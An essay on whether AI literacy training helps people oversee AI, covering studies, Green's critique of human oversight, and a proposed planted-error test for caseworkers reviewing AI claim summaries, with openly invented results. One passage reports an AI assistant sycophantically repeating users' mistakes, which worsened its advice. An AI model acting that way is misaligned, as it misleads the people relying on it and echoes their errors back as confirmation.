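In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a moderate difference of a little over half a standard deviation. Because these were self-ratings, the lesson may have raised their confidence more than their ability.

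*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) measured results more directly by having participants rank items for a survival scenario with an AI assistant's help, before and after a lesson on AI literacy. The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings, which depended mainly on how good their first rankings had been. People who started with better rankings also got better advice, and the advice was worse when the assistant repeated more of the user's mistakes. Repeating a user's mistakes is a form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. A caseworker who tells a chatbot that a claim looks fraudulent and then asks for its opinion may just hear his own suspicion repeated.

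Training tied to a particular job looks more promising, although the evidence comes from very few people. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes AI training for two groups of 13 US Navy trainees who would work with robots. The trainees practised spotting failures, checking data and choosing tools in simulations. They got better at practical tasks, but their scores on general AI literacy tests didn't reflect the improvement and didn't broadly predict who would do well in a final competition.

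A set of multiple-choice questions about naval situations predicted performance better than a general AI literacy test did. One question described a system for predicting landing gear failures, whose designers were comparing its predictions with engineers' reports. Many reports said only "mechanical issue", and the right answer was that the system might struggle to learn from such inconsistent labels. Someone could work that out without knowing much technical vocabulary. A general test might instead ask which field of research belongs to AI.

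### Courses for older adults

Older people can learn to evaluate what they read online. Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock of Stanford University studied a digital media literacy course for older adults during the 2020 US election. The 143 participants correctly judged whether news was true or false 64 percent of the time before the course and 85 percent afterwards. A comparison group of 238 people who didn't take the course went from 55 to 57 percent. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, so those who took the course may have been keener to learn.

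The course taught people to check claims against other sources, which is also useful with a chatbot. But news is often easier to check than an AI summary of someone's medical file, and the study predates ChatGPT. The study suggests that age doesn't prevent people from learning to evaluate information, but it is weaker evidence that any particular AI course works.

Many AI courses for older people focus on how to use AI. OpenAI, for example, works with AARP, a large American membership organization for people aged 50 and over, to offer AI training. An early lesson covered using ChatGPT to help spot scams, which often target older people. This is a useful skill, but learners would need a different lesson to learn how to tell when ChatGPT itself is wrong.

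OpenAI may gain customers from lessons that make people comfortable with ChatGPT. AARP earns royalties from UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans under AARP's name, so a course on challenging an insurer's algorithm could be awkward for AARP. These interests don't prove that the workshops are poor. Most people who have never used a chatbot need to start with the basics, and practice gives them a chance to see it make mistakes.

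Attendance figures and satisfaction surveys can't show whether people learned to judge AI answers or only to use AI. A better test would be to show people ten chatbot answers before the course, some right and some wrong, and ask which they would act on, then repeat this with ten different answers afterwards. A course that taught people only how to use chatbots might make them more willing to accept the wrong answers along with the right ones.

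### What training can't fix

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in a 2022 article. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. The policies can then do harm by letting an agency defend a faulty system on the grounds that a person checks it. On this view, training is a distraction because it treats a badly designed arrangement as a lack of skill among overseers.

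Limited time is one constraint on overseers. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), written by the EU's data protection supervisor, cites aviation research in which time pressure made people more likely to accept a computer's solution without looking for contrary evidence.

Loyalty to an employer can also weaken oversight. The same report describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A course on automation bias wouldn't address those priorities, because the professionals may have understood the recommendations well.

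Even relevant expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When a wrong AI suggestion appeared without explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent. Some would have been wrong without the AI too, but people who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

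Supporters of training can reply that some failures come from a lack of it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots didn't recognize that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the crew lacked adequate training to fly manually in those conditions. More authority wouldn't have helped, since the pilots already had full control.

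The kind of training also matters. The European Union's data protection supervisor recommends showing overseers real cases in which the system failed, and cites research in which people who experienced failures during training were less likely to rely on automation uncritically. It also suggests that overseers record their own decision before seeing the system's, where time allows. They can then compare the two, and their agency can see how often the system changes people's minds.

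Article 26 partly addresses Green's criticism because it requires authority and support as well as training. But an agency could still claim to have given overseers authority and support without checking whether they have them. Eguiluz and colleagues note that overseers also often lack clear guidance on when to override a system. This is more a gap in the agency's rules than in anyone's AI literacy.

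Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and would give the public a chance to review it. Where an overseer's job is to check individual outputs, the agency can collect much of that evidence itself.

### Testing one reviewing post

Airports already test their security screeners with planted errors. Software adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could do something similar for a caseworker who checks AI summaries of claims:

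1. Two experienced colleagues check 160 past summaries against the full files and change the names. They leave 120 correct summaries as they are and put one error into each of the other 40.
2. Half of the errors take knowledge of benefits to spot, such as a back payment counted as monthly income. The others are typical AI mistakes, such as a quotation from a letter that isn't in the file.
3. The agency mixes these cases into two months of ordinary work. The caseworker knows that tests take place but not which cases are tests. Someone removes each test case before it can affect a payment.
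4. A catch counts only if the caseworker says what is wrong. The agency also counts the correct summaries he rejects.
5. The agency sets the pass mark beforehand, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does to claimants.

Suppose that the caseworker takes the test three times, with new cases each time. These results are invented:

| Conditions | Benefits errors caught | AI errors caught | Correct summaries rejected |
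|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes per claim | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 12 of 120 |
| The same, after a lesson on past AI failures | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 120 |
| Ten minutes per claim, after the lesson | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 120 |

The first row shows that he knows the benefits rules but not how AI tends to fail, so a lesson on those failures makes more sense than a general course. The third row supports Green, because extra time helps even after the lesson.

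If the tool writes 10,000 summaries a year and 5 percent are wrong, the number of errors he misses is

10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − share caught)

That comes to 175 errors at first, 100 after the lesson and 25 with more time. With the extra time, the caseworker would also reject fewer correct summaries, 475 instead of 950. This would take about 1,000 more hours a year (10,000 × 6 minutes), which is more than half of a full-time job. The agency can now decide whether those hours are worth paying for, and it can no longer blame the caseworker for errors that the workload causes.

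The lesson appears to raise one caseworker's catch rate for AI errors by 30 percentage points, but with results from only one person, the margin of error is about 29 points. The agency should combine results from several caseworkers before it buys the course for everyone.

Planting too many errors would also make the test easier than the job. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If the caseworker handles 1,600 summaries in the two months, the planted errors raise the share of wrong summaries from 5 to only about 7 percent, so he shouldn't become much more alert.

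The agency needs to repeat the test whenever the AI system changes. A new version might stop inventing letters but start confusing claimants with the same surname. A good score on the old test would then show only that people can catch an error the system no longer makes. Bogart and colleagues had to drop a question from an AI literacy test because its answer assumed that a person could identify an AI by making ironic remarks, which AI has since learned to understand. Even if the system stays the same, the agency should retest periodically, because people may check less carefully after months without seeing a mistake.

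The test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and it can't reveal a bias that appears only across thousands of claims. The agency still needs audits for those.

### Why a test is fairer than judging by age

Age would be a poor substitute for such a test even if older reviewers were somewhat worse on average. Suppose that younger reviewers' d′ were 0.36 higher than older reviewers', with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. If an agency picked one reviewer at random from each group, the older one would still have the higher score about a third of the time:

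P(older scores higher) = Φ(−0.36 ÷ (0.6 × √2)) ≈ 0.34

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. No study has yet shown that such a gap exists.

A test also gives people a way to improve. A 64-year-old who misses invented letters can learn to look for them and retake the test, but she can't change her age. The test would also catch the confident young chatbot user who misses the back payment, whereas an age rule would let him through. Employers who rejected reviewers because of their age would also risk breaking age discrimination law in the United States and the EU.

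All staff have to take the same test. An agency that tested only its older staff would in effect bring back the age rule, and it would not learn how many errors its younger staff miss. It should also offer larger text or other adjustments to anyone who needs them, so that trouble reading small print doesn't affect a test of how well people check claims.

No employer can set such a test for an elected committee chair. Voters decide whether she is fit for the job, and they mostly have to judge her by the questions she asks in public.
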